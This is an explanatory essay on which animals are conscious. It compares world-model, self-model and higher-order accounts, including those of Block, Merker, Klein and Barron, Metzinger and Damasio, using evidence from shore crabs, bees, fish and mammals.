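# Which animals are conscious? World models, self-models and the evidence from crabs to mammals

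## World model, self-model and self-consciousness: what the question is

Researchers on animal consciousness study which animals have experiences and what those experiences are like. Scientists mostly avoided the subject for much of the twentieth century, but since about 2000 it has grown into a field that includes neuroscientists, psychologists, animal welfare scientists and philosophers. They agree on little about what a brain must do for an animal to feel anything. Many theories explain consciousness in terms of what an animal represents. Some require only that it represent the world around it. Stricter ones require that it also represent its own body or attention, and the strictest require that it represent its own mind. The example of a shore crab running for shelter shows how these requirements differ.

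Shore crabs (*Carcinus maenas*) spend daytime low tides in dark crevices under rocks, out of sight of predators. Experimenters imitate this with a brightly lit arena that contains a low, dark shelter. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a review of such experiments, reports that all the crabs quickly leave the light for the shelter, and that a crab put back in the light typically returns to the shelter. Crabs also detect danger by smell. *Olfactory Cues in the Odour Plume of Predatory Fish Reduce Foraging* reports that shore crabs that smelled gilt-head sea bream took longer to look for food, or gave up and started to escape, although no fish touched them.

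We can ask whether the running crab represents the beach. It might have a record of where the rocks are and use that to pick a crevice. Or it might just head for whatever looks darkest, which requires only the light reaching its eyes at that moment. A dash towards a visible shelter fits both explanations.

Whether the crab represents its own body is a separate question. To fit under the rock, it could use a stored estimate of its shell's width, or it could push in until the rock stops it. Another question is whether the crab knows that it is the one running. Its nervous system may register that its legs are moving without the crab having anything like the thought "I am running".

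Does the glare, the smell of the bream or getting into the dark feel like anything to the crab? Showing that the crab models the beach, models its own body or thinks of itself as "I" does not obviously answer this question, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether it does.

### Experience, access and sentience

The usual way to describe experience comes from Nagel (1974). In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, he writes that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like *for* the organism". He means how things are for the subject, not what the experience resembles. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and "conscious" has this sense in the question of which animals are conscious. Standard examples are seeing, smelling and being in pain.

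Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and that the best anyone can do is give synonyms and examples. He mainly wants to distinguish it from what he calls access consciousness. A mental state is access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block does not make speech a requirement, because he wants the definition to allow chimpanzees to have access-conscious states.

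Block's examples show how each might occur without the other. In the first, you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's description, you experienced the noise all along, but the information became available for you to think about and act on only at noon. The second example starts from blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance about what is there when someone presses them to choose. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is a line in the blind area pops into his head. That patient would have access to the information with no visual experience of the line. Block doesn't claim that such a patient exists, only that the idea makes sense.

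Access is much easier to test in a crab than experience is, since one can watch what the crab does with its information. Evidence of access may also help with the question about experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* compares the case with fever and influenza, which are different things and can each occur without the other, although fever is still evidence of influenza.

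Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) reject Block's division in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, arguing that phenomenal character and access are two conditions that every conscious state must meet. On their account, sensory information that has the right format but cannot influence the rest of the system is unconscious, and so is information that the system uses but that has no felt quality. Phillips's *In defense of a distinction* supports Block. The dispute probably matters less for crabs than for human patients. A crab that runs from the light is plainly using visual information, and the hard question is whether that sort of use comes with any experience.

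Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The word causes confusion because many writers use it for phenomenal consciousness in general, as Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*. The narrower meaning is the useful one for animal welfare. An animal that saw colours and heard sounds but neither liked nor disliked anything would be conscious without being sentient, though nobody has shown that such an animal exists.

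None of these is self-consciousness, which Block defines as having a concept of the self and being able to use it to think about oneself. He says dogs and monkeys may lack that concept, but no one should deny that they feel pain. He also argues that what an experience is like cannot consist in its being about me. Experiences often seem to come with a sense that they are mine, but experiences of red and green have that sense equally and still feel different.

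This shows that the two ideas are distinct. It doesn't show that an animal can have experiences without self-consciousness, because things that differ in meaning can still always occur together. Higher-order theories claim something close to that, namely that a mental state is conscious only if the subject represents itself as being in that state. Block thinks that if a theory implies that dogs and babies feel nothing, the burden of proof is on its defenders, who need a very good argument. That seems fair for dogs, but it is less persuasive for crabs, because we have no firm common-sense view about whether they feel anything.

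### Representing the world, representing oneself, and knowing that it is oneself

A world model is an internal representation of the surroundings that an animal can use to predict, navigate or choose, rather than only react to the present stimulus. A crab would be using one if it set off for a crevice it could no longer see, by a route it had never taken, but it wouldn't need one just to steer towards darkness.

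A self-model is an animal's internal representation of itself, for example of its body, actions or attention. The body model is the part that represents the body's size, shape, position and boundaries. An animal can have a self-model without recognising that it is the one represented.

An animal has to know where things are in relation to it, but philosophers disagree about whether its world model must therefore include the animal itself. When you look across a room, you see the wall as in front of you and the bookcase as to your left. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) explains, some hold that your own body is therefore part of what you see, as the point from which everything has its direction. Others hold that vision represents the wall simply as "ahead" and the bookcase as "to the left", without representing what they are ahead or to the left *of*.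 A photograph similarly has a viewpoint without showing the camera. If the second view is right, an animal could have a world model without a self-model, and could find its way around a detailed layout of rocks and pools without representing itself at the centre.

The simplest candidates for a self-model involve movement. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* gives the example of an earthworm, which pulls back quickly when something touches it but not when crawling stimulates its skin in the same way. The worm's nervous system somehow treats touch that the worm causes differently from touch that comes from outside.

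In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed a mechanism for this. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, called the efference copy, and uses it to predict and cancel the sensory effects of the movement. Whatever remains must come from the world. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes their test on flies. When a fly's surroundings drift across its view, it normally turns with them to keep the view steady, but not when its own voluntary turn causes the drift. The experimenters rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal motion its eyes detected. Once such a fly started to move in either direction, it circled continuously.

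Reversing the flies' vision would have made no difference if they just switched off the following reflex whenever they moved. The circling makes sense if the brain instead subtracts a prediction from the visual signal. The reversed signal no longer matches the prediction, so the subtraction increases the apparent motion of the surroundings. The fly turns to follow that motion, and the turn produces more of it.

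An efference copy is arguably too thin to call a model of the self, since it represents one command for a moment, while a body model would hold lasting facts about shape and size. It is still a reasonable place to start, because an animal can behave as one thing, distinct from its surroundings, without containing any representation of itself. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) describes a "body-self", a way of organising a body so that its movements and senses work together and the animal acts as a single unit. This needs no efference copy. Nor does it always need neurons, since sponges, which have no nervous system, use sensory cilia to monitor the water flow they produce.

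Self-consciousness requires more than a self-model. It is awareness of oneself *as oneself*, and it includes awareness of one's own mental states or of persisting through time. The philosopher John Perry gave the standard illustration in 1979. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and the trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had been thinking about himself all along, as someone who was making a mess, but he stopped to look in his own cart only once he thought "I am making a mess".

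Perry had a concept of himself all along and only failed to apply it, but a fly may have no such concept. Its brain can use a copy of a turning command (an efference copy) without the fly having to think "I turned". So a self-model without self-consciousness seems possible, and it is probably common if efference copies count as self-models.

Phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience from the first-person point of view, hold that every experience, including thirst and pain, involves a minimal self-consciousness before any reflection on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* sets out this view. If this view is right, a crab that felt pain would be self-conscious in this minimal sense. We can't use this kind of self-consciousness to test which animals are conscious, because we would already have to know that the animal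 has experiences.

### What people mean by "self-aware"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "self-aware". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals separates several senses of it:

- keeping track of how one's own actions change what one senses, as the fly does when it turns
- awareness of one's body, either as a physical object or as the thing with which one perceives and acts
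- awareness of one's own mental states, for example of being unsure
- awareness of oneself as others see one, or as a member of a group
- awareness of oneself as a lasting character in the stories that oneself and others tell, which is roughly what it is to have a life story

According to the entry, the most basic forms are probably very widespread among animals, while having a life story may be uniquely human. Fitch and colleagues find little agreement on what awareness of self requires, and some researchers treat it as so basic that it may be the same thing as sentience. A report that a species is self-aware therefore tells us very little unless we know which sense of the term it uses. The shore crab very likely keeps track of its own movements, but it almost certainly doesn't have a life story. Experiments could tell us something about the senses in between.

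### Which animals are conscious, and what it is like to be them

It also helps to separate the question of which animals besides humans are conscious from the question of what, if anything, their experiences are like. The encyclopedia calls these the distribution question and the phenomenological question.

Nagel's essay is about the second of these. He assumes that bats have experiences, and says he chose them over wasps or flounders because people gradually lose faith that animals more distant from us have any experience at all. He doubts that humans can form more than a rough conception of a bat's experience. We can suppose that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, but we can't conceive what it is like to perceive a moth by sonar.

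The privacy of experience does not by itself stop science from finding out which animals have it, though people sometimes argue that it does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, privacy at most makes it hard to know what an animal's experience is like. To conclude that we can't know whether the animal has any, one must also assume that experience explains nothing an animal does apart from speaking. If experience helps to explain some other behaviour, that behaviour can be evidence for it, just as any effect can be evidence for its cause. Two public declarations by scientists, in 2012 and 2024, rest on evidence of that kind.

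A crab with stalked eyes and a sense of smell tuned to fish in the water may have experiences that no human could imagine, but we might still find good reason to think that it has experiences. The question of which animals are conscious may not have a sharp answer, because some animals may be borderline cases. This is different from saying that some animals are more conscious than others.

### The family tree

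Researchers who think consciousness extends well beyond mammals and birds usually name three groups as the best candidates: vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. All three include animals with large, active bodies and with brains that can represent the layout of the space around them. They are only distantly related:

- a small, probably worm-like animal, the last common ancestor of all three groups
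  - vertebrates: fishes, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals
  - the branch that led to both arthropods and molluscs
    - arthropods: insects, spiders and crustaceans, the last including decapods such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps
    - molluscs: snails, clams and the cephalopods, which are octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses

Crabs are more closely related to bees than to octopuses, and more closely related to octopuses than to fish. The ancestor that crabs share with mammals lived more than 500 million years ago, and nobody knows whether it was conscious. If it was not, but crabs, octopuses and mammals all are, then consciousness evolved at least twice. If the later ancestor that crabs share with octopuses also was not conscious, then consciousness evolved at least three times.

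When two mammals react to injury in the same way, their shared inheritance makes it likely that similar machinery produces the reaction. That inference is much weaker for a mammal and a crab, whose brains have evolved separately for most of the history of animals. We can't learn much by comparing the parts of a crab's brain with ours, so we have to ask what its brain does. This is one reason so much of the debate is about what a brain must represent for an animal to be conscious.

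There are three main positions on what an animal needs to be conscious. The most inclusive is that an animal is conscious if its brain models the world from the animal's own point of view. People who hold this view tend to include insects and crabs along with vertebrates and cephalopods. Others think the animal must also have a model of itself, for instance of its body or its attention. They tend to include mammals and birds and to exclude crabs and insects or leave them in doubt, depending on how simple a self-model they will accept. The strictest position is that only an animal that can represent its own mental states has any experiences, which tends to limit consciousness to humans and perhaps apes and a few other animals.

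## The view that a world model with a point of view is enough

People who hold the most inclusive of the three positions think an animal is conscious if it decides what to do next using a single model that represents things by where they are from the animal's own position and how good or bad they are for it. They don't think just any internal map is enough. A crab with such a model would represent the crevice as over to the left and worth reaching. On this view, there would be something it is like to be the crab, even if it never recognises itself or thinks about its own mind.

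The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker developed the best-known version of this view for vertebrates. The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron later extended it to insects.

### Merker's midbrain theory

*The liabilities of mobility* (Merker, 2005) starts from a problem that movement causes. When you turn your head, the image of the room sweeps across your eyes, yet you experience your head as turning and the room as still. You are unaware of the corrections that keep the room still, and of most of the muscles involved. Merker takes this as a clue that experience is there to give us a stable world to act in, without the processing that makes it stable. He infers that consciousness arose in mobile animals with centralised brains, as a solution to problems in deciding what to do.

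An efference copy, like the one that lets a fly discount its own turns, solves part of this problem. Vertebrates have a further problem because their eyes swivel. The same spot on the retina can correspond to different directions, so what an animal sees won't line up with what it hears unless its brain accounts for the position of its eyes.

*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) adds a second problem. Animals need food, shelter and mates, which are rarely in the same place and call for incompatible behaviour. At each moment an animal has to settle which need is most pressing, which object to go for and which movement to make. Merker calls this the "selection triangle", because each answer depends on the other two. The nearer of two insects may be the worse target if the frog would have to turn round to catch it, and neither is worth the effort if the frog is full. Merker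 argues that a brain saves effort by putting targets, actions and needs into one common frame, where they can constrain each other, instead of handling them separately.

He thinks the vertebrate midbrain and the structures next to it do this:

- The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, holds stacked maps of the space around the animal from vision, hearing and touch. Some species add echolocation or a sense of electric fields.
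- The hypothalamus regulates motives such as hunger, fear and sex, and sends signals to the deeper layers of the colliculus.
- The substantia nigra brings in information about possible actions from the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select movements.

According to Merker, a brain is conscious if it simulates a body inside a world and the animal's needs bias that simulation. We occupy the origin of the simulation's coordinates and see everything from there, though we never see the origin itself. In humans it seems to lie behind the bridge of the nose.

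Merker's best example of how needs enter experience is breathing. We breathe without noticing while the gases in our blood stay within normal limits. When they go outside those limits, we feel panic and may have to do something about our surroundings, such as getting our head above water. Merker thinks a need enters experience when it bears on what to do next.

Merker also has an anatomical argument. No nerve that drives a muscle starts above the midbrain, so everything the rest of the brain works out has to pass through a narrow stretch of brainstem before it can affect behaviour. Merker (2013) points out in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* that in humans, some 20 billion neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, must act through about a hundred thousand motor neurons. He suggests that the many tentative estimates in the cortex become a single best estimate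 somewhere along this path, and that we experience this best estimate. The bottleneck shows that the brain must discard a lot of information on the way to the muscles, but not that experience arises there, and many neuroscientists think the cortex is essential for experience.

All vertebrates share the outline of this brain plan, so Merker's theory implies that fish are conscious, as mammals are. In his view, a larger forebrain gives an animal more to experience but isn't what makes it conscious. He illustrates the range with an Indian "scale of sentience", which starts with the bare thought "This" and ends with "So this is I who am affected by this which is so." Even a creature at the bottom of the scale has experiences, but only the top stage is self-consciousness.

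### From the midbrain to the insect brain

In 2007 Merker doubted that insects had anything comparable. Much of an insect's nervous system lies in clusters of neurons along its body. An ant's body can survive without its brain and still perform many complex behaviours if suitably stimulated, whereas a vertebrate dies within seconds of losing its brain. Klein and Barron reply in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016) that this decentralised picture of insects is out of date, because quite small injuries to the right part of the brain can abolish an insect's voluntary control of its behaviour.

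The central argument, which Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, set out, is short. In vertebrates, the midbrain's model of the moving animal in its surroundings is sufficient for experience. Structures in the insect brain do the same job. So insects can have experiences too. The parallels they draw are between what the parts do, since the two kinds of brain look nothing alike:

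| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex, in the middle of the brain |
| Learning what things are worth | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Signalling hunger and other internal states | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Settling the competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region that connects the others |

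Crustaceans and arachnids have structures that share an evolutionary origin with the insect central complex, so if the argument works for bees, it has a good chance of working for shore crabs. In *Insect consciousness*, a reply to commentators, Klein and Barron (2016) say they would welcome extending the discussion to decapods and that crustaceans would be a very informative test.

An obvious worry is that insect brains are too small. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, against 68 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a human. Klein and Barron answer that the number of neurons matters only if it limits how a brain can be organised. Merker (2016), in *Insects join the consciousness fray*, agrees, and compares this to DNA copying, which works the same way for short and very long strands. He adds that about 164,000 pixels would be enough to represent everything a person sees with one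 eye in black and white. If experience depends on how neurons are arranged, a small brain could have a coarse form of it.

Klein and Barron exclude some animals. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, but their sense organs steer nearby muscles without any central model. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a centralised nervous system and can learn, but it can't sense where things are. A starving worm moves more and disperses at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee goes back to where it found food before. The worm is the more useful case because it shows that, on their view, integrating information isn't enough unless the information includes a spatial layout.

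Merker now thinks the middle of the insect brain could plausibly contain an interface like the one in vertebrates, but he wants two kinds of evidence. Physiologists would need to show that signals about the world, the body and the insect's needs meet there in one set of coordinates centred on the animal. He also suggests looking for an insect counterpart of absence epilepsy, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and may carry on with automatic movements. If an insect stayed awake during such an episode but lost its more spontaneous behaviour and kept only the automatic kind, he thinks this would be about as close to a demonstration of consciousness as outside observers can get. A sceptic could still say that the insect had lost flexible control without losing any experience.

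### The bee's decision problem

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, try to identify the relevant computation. Their example is a foraging bee that has to choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators and obstacles, and decide when to go home. A flower's value depends on her own hunger and the colony's needs. She gets the reward only when she returns to the hive, and every flight uses energy and changes what she can reach next.

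They describe this as a nonlinear multi-objective Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves through a series of states, and each action affects both its reward and its next state. "Multi-objective" means that there are several kinds of reward. "Nonlinear" means that one can't combine them into a single score by adding them up with fixed weights. A brain or computer may not be able to solve such problems exactly in reasonable time, but bees handle them well enough.

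The bee has to estimate what each possible action is worth, pick one, and learn from what happens. The phenomenal interface, as Klein and Barron call it, is whatever does the estimating. Its output for an action *a* in a state *s* is a list of numbers, one for each kind of reward:

Q(*s*, *a*) = (Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

Each number is a Q-value, a term from the study of learning by reward. It is how much reward the bee can expect if she takes that action. Her brain has to do several connected things to produce the list.

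A bee has to correct for her own movement, which comes from both her flying and gusts of wind. An efference copy accounts for her own turns. The central complex tracks an insect's heading and can maintain it for a while after the insect loses sight of the landmark it was using. Tracking its heading also lets the insect store the directions and distances it has travelled.

Eyes, antennae and flight muscles use different coordinates, and hunger has none. The interface converts all this information into a common format in which the different kinds can affect each other. Merker sometimes describes this format as a map. Klein and Barron think it can be whatever works for the animal, so a bee's could differ a lot from an ant's.

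The insect brain attaches value to things. In the mushroom bodies, neurons that signal reward change the connections between other neurons, so that the insect learns what a smell or a sight is worth. Circuits that signal hunger also alter the output of the mushroom bodies, so that food smells attract the insect only when it needs food. That output influences the central complex, and the insect turns towards the thing or away from it.

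An example with invented numbers shows what the result might look like. A bee can fly to a patch of flowers or stay in shelter. We score her food and safety from 0 to 10. The patch is equally likely to give her 8 points of food or none, and her food score can't go above 10. Her safety score is 3 if she flies in the open and 9 if she stays in shelter.

A hungry bee starts with 1 point of food. If she flies to the patch, she will end up with 9 or 1, so she can expect 5. A sated bee starts with 8 and will end up with 10 or 8, so she can expect 9.

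| | Fly to nectar (food, safety) | Shelter (food, safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry bee | (5, 3) | (1, 9) |
| Sated bee | (9, 3) | (8, 9) |

If each bee added up the two scores for each action, both would shelter (10 to 8 for the hungry bee, 17 to 12 for the sated one), and the hungry bee might starve. If each bee instead judged an action only by its lower score, the one for the need it leaves worse off, the hungry bee would fly to the nectar (3 to 1) and the sated bee would shelter (8 to 3).

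Klein and Barron don't claim that bees follow this rule. They expect different animals to use different rules of thumb, and they think the choice happens after the stage that matters for consciousness. A sum that gave food more weight when the bee was hungry would also get this case right. The table is the important part for their theory. The same patch in the same place is worth different amounts to the two bees, and no rule can compare the actions until a bee's brain has combined where the patch is, what she can do and what she needs.

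They think *C. elegans* doesn't meet this condition either. A worm that has eaten responds less to food, so its needs affect its behaviour. But its drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another, and nothing converts them into a common format.

### Representing the world "from here"

Klein and Barron argue that an animal with this kind of interface has a first-person perspective. Correcting consistently for the animal's own movement defines a space with an origin, and that space has depth because near things shift more than far things as the insect moves. The bee's brain then represents the flower as close by and to the left.

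That is different from representing the flower as to the left *of me*. Philosophers call this second kind of representation *de se*, meaning about oneself as oneself. Perry at first lacked it in the supermarket. Klein and Barron attribute only a *de hinc* representation to insects, one of the world "from here". The bee's position fixes the directions of everything else but isn't represented as another item in the scene. Their account therefore requires that an animal can see a wall as ahead without representing what the wall is ahead of.

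However, this position is hard to separate from the self-model position. The bee's brain uses information about her own turns, and Klein and Barron say that the interface separates self from non-self in a simple way. Anyone who counts an efference copy as a self-model could accept their whole account of the bee and still conclude that experience requires a self-model. Merker's version is even closer to the self-model position because it normally includes a model of the body inside the model of the world, although he allows that some animals might do without the body map. Like Klein and Barron, he denies that the animal needs any image or concept of itself.

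Theorists who start from the same mechanism, correcting for the animal's own movement, can also disagree about where experience arises. In *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, Vallortigara (2021) separates feeling from perceiving and ties feeling to signals from the animal's sense organs together with an internal evaluation of them. Klein and Barron think the correction matters because it helps give the animal a perspective on the world.

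### Other accounts and where they draw the line

The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt reach a similar list of animals with two separate criteria. In *Subjectivity “Demystified”* (2019), they assume that an animal experiences sensory images if its brain organises several senses into detailed maps of the world and body. They also assume that it has good and bad feelings if it can learn complex new behaviour from reward and punishment. By these criteria, all vertebrates, all arthropods and the cephalopods are conscious, while jellyfish, clams, sea stars and most worms are not. They date the first conscious animals to about 560 to 520 million years ago, when predators appeared and sharp distance senses became useful.

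In mammals, they trace images mainly to the cortex and feelings mainly to deeper structures, so an animal could in principle meet one of their two criteria without the other, and have a map without any feelings about what is on it. Merker's theory and the phenomenal interface both combine space and value in one system, which makes this separation less plausible.

Feinberg and Mallatt need to give more support for the second assumption. They reason that an animal must have felt a reward if it reacts to the reward and later shows by its complex behaviour that it remembers it. But Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, points out that *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, can learn to avoid harmful things, and so can a rat's spinal cord disconnected from the brain. Feinberg and Mallatt require a more complex kind of learning than this, but they still need to explain why added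 complexity should bring feeling.

In *The Cambrian Explosion and the Origins of Embodied Cognition* (2013), the philosopher Michael Trestman describes "complex active bodies", which have jointed or otherwise flexible appendages, many ways to move, senses such as eyes that work at a distance, and the ability to handle objects. Only arthropods, vertebrates and some molluscs, chiefly the cephalopods, evolved them. A crab, with its stalked eyes, ten jointed limbs and a pair of claws, clearly has such a body. An animal like this has to coordinate its body parts with the objects around it, which would be very hard without some model of both. Trestman's argument is mainly about cognition, so it is a more direct reason to expect world models in these three groups than to expect experience.

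The physiologist Michel Cabanac attributed consciousness to a much narrower range of animals, although his definition seems to cover the same ones. In *The emergence of consciousness in phylogeny* (2009), he and two colleagues define consciousness as an "abstract private model of reality" and argue that it first appeared in the early amniotes, the group that now comprises reptiles, birds and mammals. They base this on traits that they found in amniotes but not in amphibians or fish. One is emotional fever. After gentle handling, rats' body temperature rises and lizards move to a warmer spot, but frogs and goldfish showed no such response. The other traits include play, a faster heartbeat after handling, and learning to avoid a flavour that was followed by illness.

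These traits are mostly signs of emotion and pleasure, and they give little evidence about whether an animal has a model of its surroundings, so Cabanac's evidence is more relevant to sentience than to his own definition. The case for the boundary has also weakened since. In 2015 Sonia Rey and colleagues confined zebrafish in a net for fifteen minutes and found that the fish spent more time in warmer water afterwards. If emotional fever is a good sign of consciousness, at least one species of fish shows that sign.

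### Could all this happen without experience?

A spreadsheet could calculate the Q-values for our two bees, but nobody thinks it would feel hungry. Critics of Klein and Barron argue that the whole interface could likewise work without feeling. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) notes that robots arguably have the knowledge of their surroundings they need to navigate, but that there is no agreed definition of subjective experience in terms of what it does. Some philosophers suggest that bees are "natural zombies", which do everything Klein and Barron describe but feel nothing.

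Klein and Barron concede that they haven't shown otherwise. They assume that activity in certain brain structures is sufficient for experience, then try to describe that activity in terms general enough to apply to other species. If the description matches the structure of experience, which includes a point of view and things that matter to the subject, they count the match as evidence that they have identified the right process. They don't try to derive experience from computation, and they think it unreasonable to demand that they do.

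In their reply to commentators, Klein and Barron suggest that some of the resistance to their view comes from a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Under this rule, one should not explain behaviour by a "higher" mental process if a "lower" one will do. They answer that the rule counts against insect experience only if experience is a higher process rather than a basic and widespread one, which is what the two sides disagree about. This seems right, but it only removes a presumption against their view and gives no reason to think that bees feel anything.

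Their more interesting defence is a comparison with early gene mapping. In the 1910s the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan explained why fruit flies tend to inherit some traits together. The genes for those traits lie on the same chromosome, and the closer together they are, the less often they separate when chromosomes exchange pieces. Morgan had to assume that chromosomes had something to do with heredity, but he didn't need to know how they carried it. Klein and Barron hope to describe the mechanisms of experience in the same way, before anyone knows why those mechanisms produce it.

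The comparison is a good defence of working with an unexplained assumption, but it gives less support to the assumption itself. Morgan could breed flies and count how many offspring had white eyes or short wings, so he could independently check whether his maps were right. We have no similar way to check a bee's experiences. We can check experiences at all well only in humans who can tell us about them, so the case for bees depends on how good the evidence is that a midbrain interface is enough for consciousness in humans.

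Birch thinks that evidence is weak, and that the weakness is hard to avoid. To show that the midbrain is enough, Merker needs people who are conscious without a working cortex. Such people can't report what they experience, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour, as they do with animals. Patients with blindsight, whose midbrain is intact, also seem to count against the theory. Birch describes a general dilemma. If a theory requires a lot for consciousness, reports from healthy adults can support it, but it won't tell us which animals meet a weaker standard. If it requires little, many animals qualify, but there is less human evidence that so little is enough. So it is reasonable to accept that if Merker is right about humans, then bees are conscious, and still be unsure whether they are.

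It is also hard to decide how abstractly to describe the interface. Klein and Barron call the computation π and admit that nobody yet knows exactly what it is. The description has to be loose enough to cover blind people, who are also conscious, and bees, if the theory is right about insects. But a very loose description would also cover a robot vacuum cleaner, which moves around, tracks its position and maps the room. Klein and Barron reply that a system has to solve these problems in the right way, and that the vacuum cleaner probably doesn't. Until someone specifies π, though, we can't check whether bees or crabs do.

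Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, argue that experience also requires a brain to be aware of its own processing. Klein and Barron had already answered an earlier version of Key's argument. They replied that if the requirement is only that some neurons summarise or feed back on the activity of others, insects meet it, because neurons in a bee's visual system summarise what its eyes detect, and higher centres send signals back to the sensory areas. They doubted that this would satisfy Key, who wanted networks that observe the brain's own sensory processing. A bee can correct for its own turning and weigh a flower against its hunger without anything in its brain representing that it is seeing the flower.

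## The view that experience needs a model of the self

On Klein and Barron's account, a bee has a point of view, but its brain doesn't have to represent anyone as having it. People who hold the second position think a model of the world becomes an experience only when the system also represents a subject to whom the world appears. Without that, they argue, the model is like a map in a drawer, which shows where things are even though those things don't appear to anybody.

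Unlike higher-order theories, this view doesn't require an animal to reflect on its own thoughts. The animal might represent itself only as a body that something is acting on, or as something paying attention to a flower.

The argument has a gap. Every experience belongs to some subject, but it doesn't follow that the subject's brain must represent that subject. Defenders need a further reason to think that experience requires a self-model, and they disagree about what it is.

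### Metzinger: a model that nobody recognises as a model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Being No One* (2003) that there are no selves, in the sense of things inside us that have our experiences. He thinks there are only organisms with models of themselves in their brains. In his view, when such a model is active and the organism can't recognise it as a model, the organism has the experience of being someone.

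Metzinger wants to explain ownership, among other things. He argues that my leg and my headache seem to be mine because my brain has built them into its model of me. People who have lost an arm often still feel it there, as their own, because the model still includes it. Conversely, after some strokes, people insist that their own paralysed arm belongs to somebody else.

He also wants to explain perspective, by which he means that the brain represents the self as standing in a relation to something. This takes more than a point from which directions are measured, because the content is roughly "I am looking at this flower" and not just "flower, ahead".

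Metzinger calls a model "transparent" if the system that uses it can't tell that it is a model. We see the flower and feel the leg, but introspection doesn't reveal the processing that produced either. He compares the brain to a flight simulator so realistic that a pilot inside would believe he was flying a real aircraft. But the brain has no pilot inside it, so it has to simulate the pilot too. Metzinger thinks that if I could recognise my self-model as a model, I would have a representation of myself without the feeling of being that self.

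Transparency is probably not a demanding condition for animals. Recognising a model as a model takes sophistication, and nobody suggests that a shore crab can do it. If a crab has a self-model at all, that model is very likely transparent.

Metzinger's theory gives the second position limited support. He thinks the most basic form of consciousness is the appearance of a world, and he allows that a world could appear without a self. In his view, the self-model explains why ordinary experience has a subject at its centre.

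### Damasio's levels of self

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio ties the self to the regulation of the body. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), he distinguishes three levels:

- The protoself is a set of neural maps that track the state of the body from moment to moment, including its chemistry, organs and muscles.
- The core self arises when something affects the protoself. The brain maps the object, maps the body, and then maps the fact that the object is changing the body. It does this afresh for each object, without words.
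- The autobiographical self adds memories and plans, which connect these moments into the life of one individual.

Damasio originally thought that experience begins with the core self. For a shore crab to experience the smell of a bream, its brain would have to register the smell, register its own body tensing, and represent the smell as the cause of the tensing. In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), he argued that the protoself already produces simple feelings, such as the feeling of being alive, mainly in the upper brainstem. All vertebrates have a brainstem, so many more animals could be conscious on this later view.

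Damasio's most striking evidence comes from epilepsy. He describes a patient who stopped in mid-sentence, drank from a coffee cup, got up and walked towards the door without responding to his name, and later remembered none of it. The man could find the cup and the door, so his brain was still representing the room. Damasio concludes that the patient had lost the core self and, with it, all experience.

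If he is right, the man had a working world model but no self to experience it, which would support the second position. But the man may have had experiences that he didn't store in memory. Such a seizure also disrupts much of the brain, so we can't tell whether losing the self-model or losing something else ended his experience. Merker interprets similar seizures as a failure of the midbrain's model of the world.

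### Sorting the vertebrates

*Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates* (Fabbro, Aglioti and colleagues, 2015) applies a version of these levels to whole classes of animals. Its "primary self" corresponds to Damasio's protoself. Newborn babies already show signs of it, since they turn their heads more often towards an examiner's touch on the cheek than towards their own. The core self includes a sense of owning one's body and of causing one's movements. The levels above it are self-consciousness, which researchers usually test with mirrors, and a narrative self, which joins memories into a story.

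| | Primary self | Core self | Self-consciousness | Narrative self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bony fishes | Yes | Uncertain | No | No |
| Amphibians | Yes | Uncertain | No | No |
| Reptiles | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Birds | Yes | Yes | Magpies | No |
| Mammals other than humans | Yes | Yes | Chimpanzees, orangutans, dolphins, elephants | No |
| Humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They think every class also represents the world. Goldfish have a second kind of map besides the body-centred one in the roof of the midbrain, and it doesn't depend on where the fish is. After training, goldfish can swim straight to a reward from a starting point they have never used. Damage to the forebrain removes this ability, while damage to the midbrain roof impairs orientation relative to the body.

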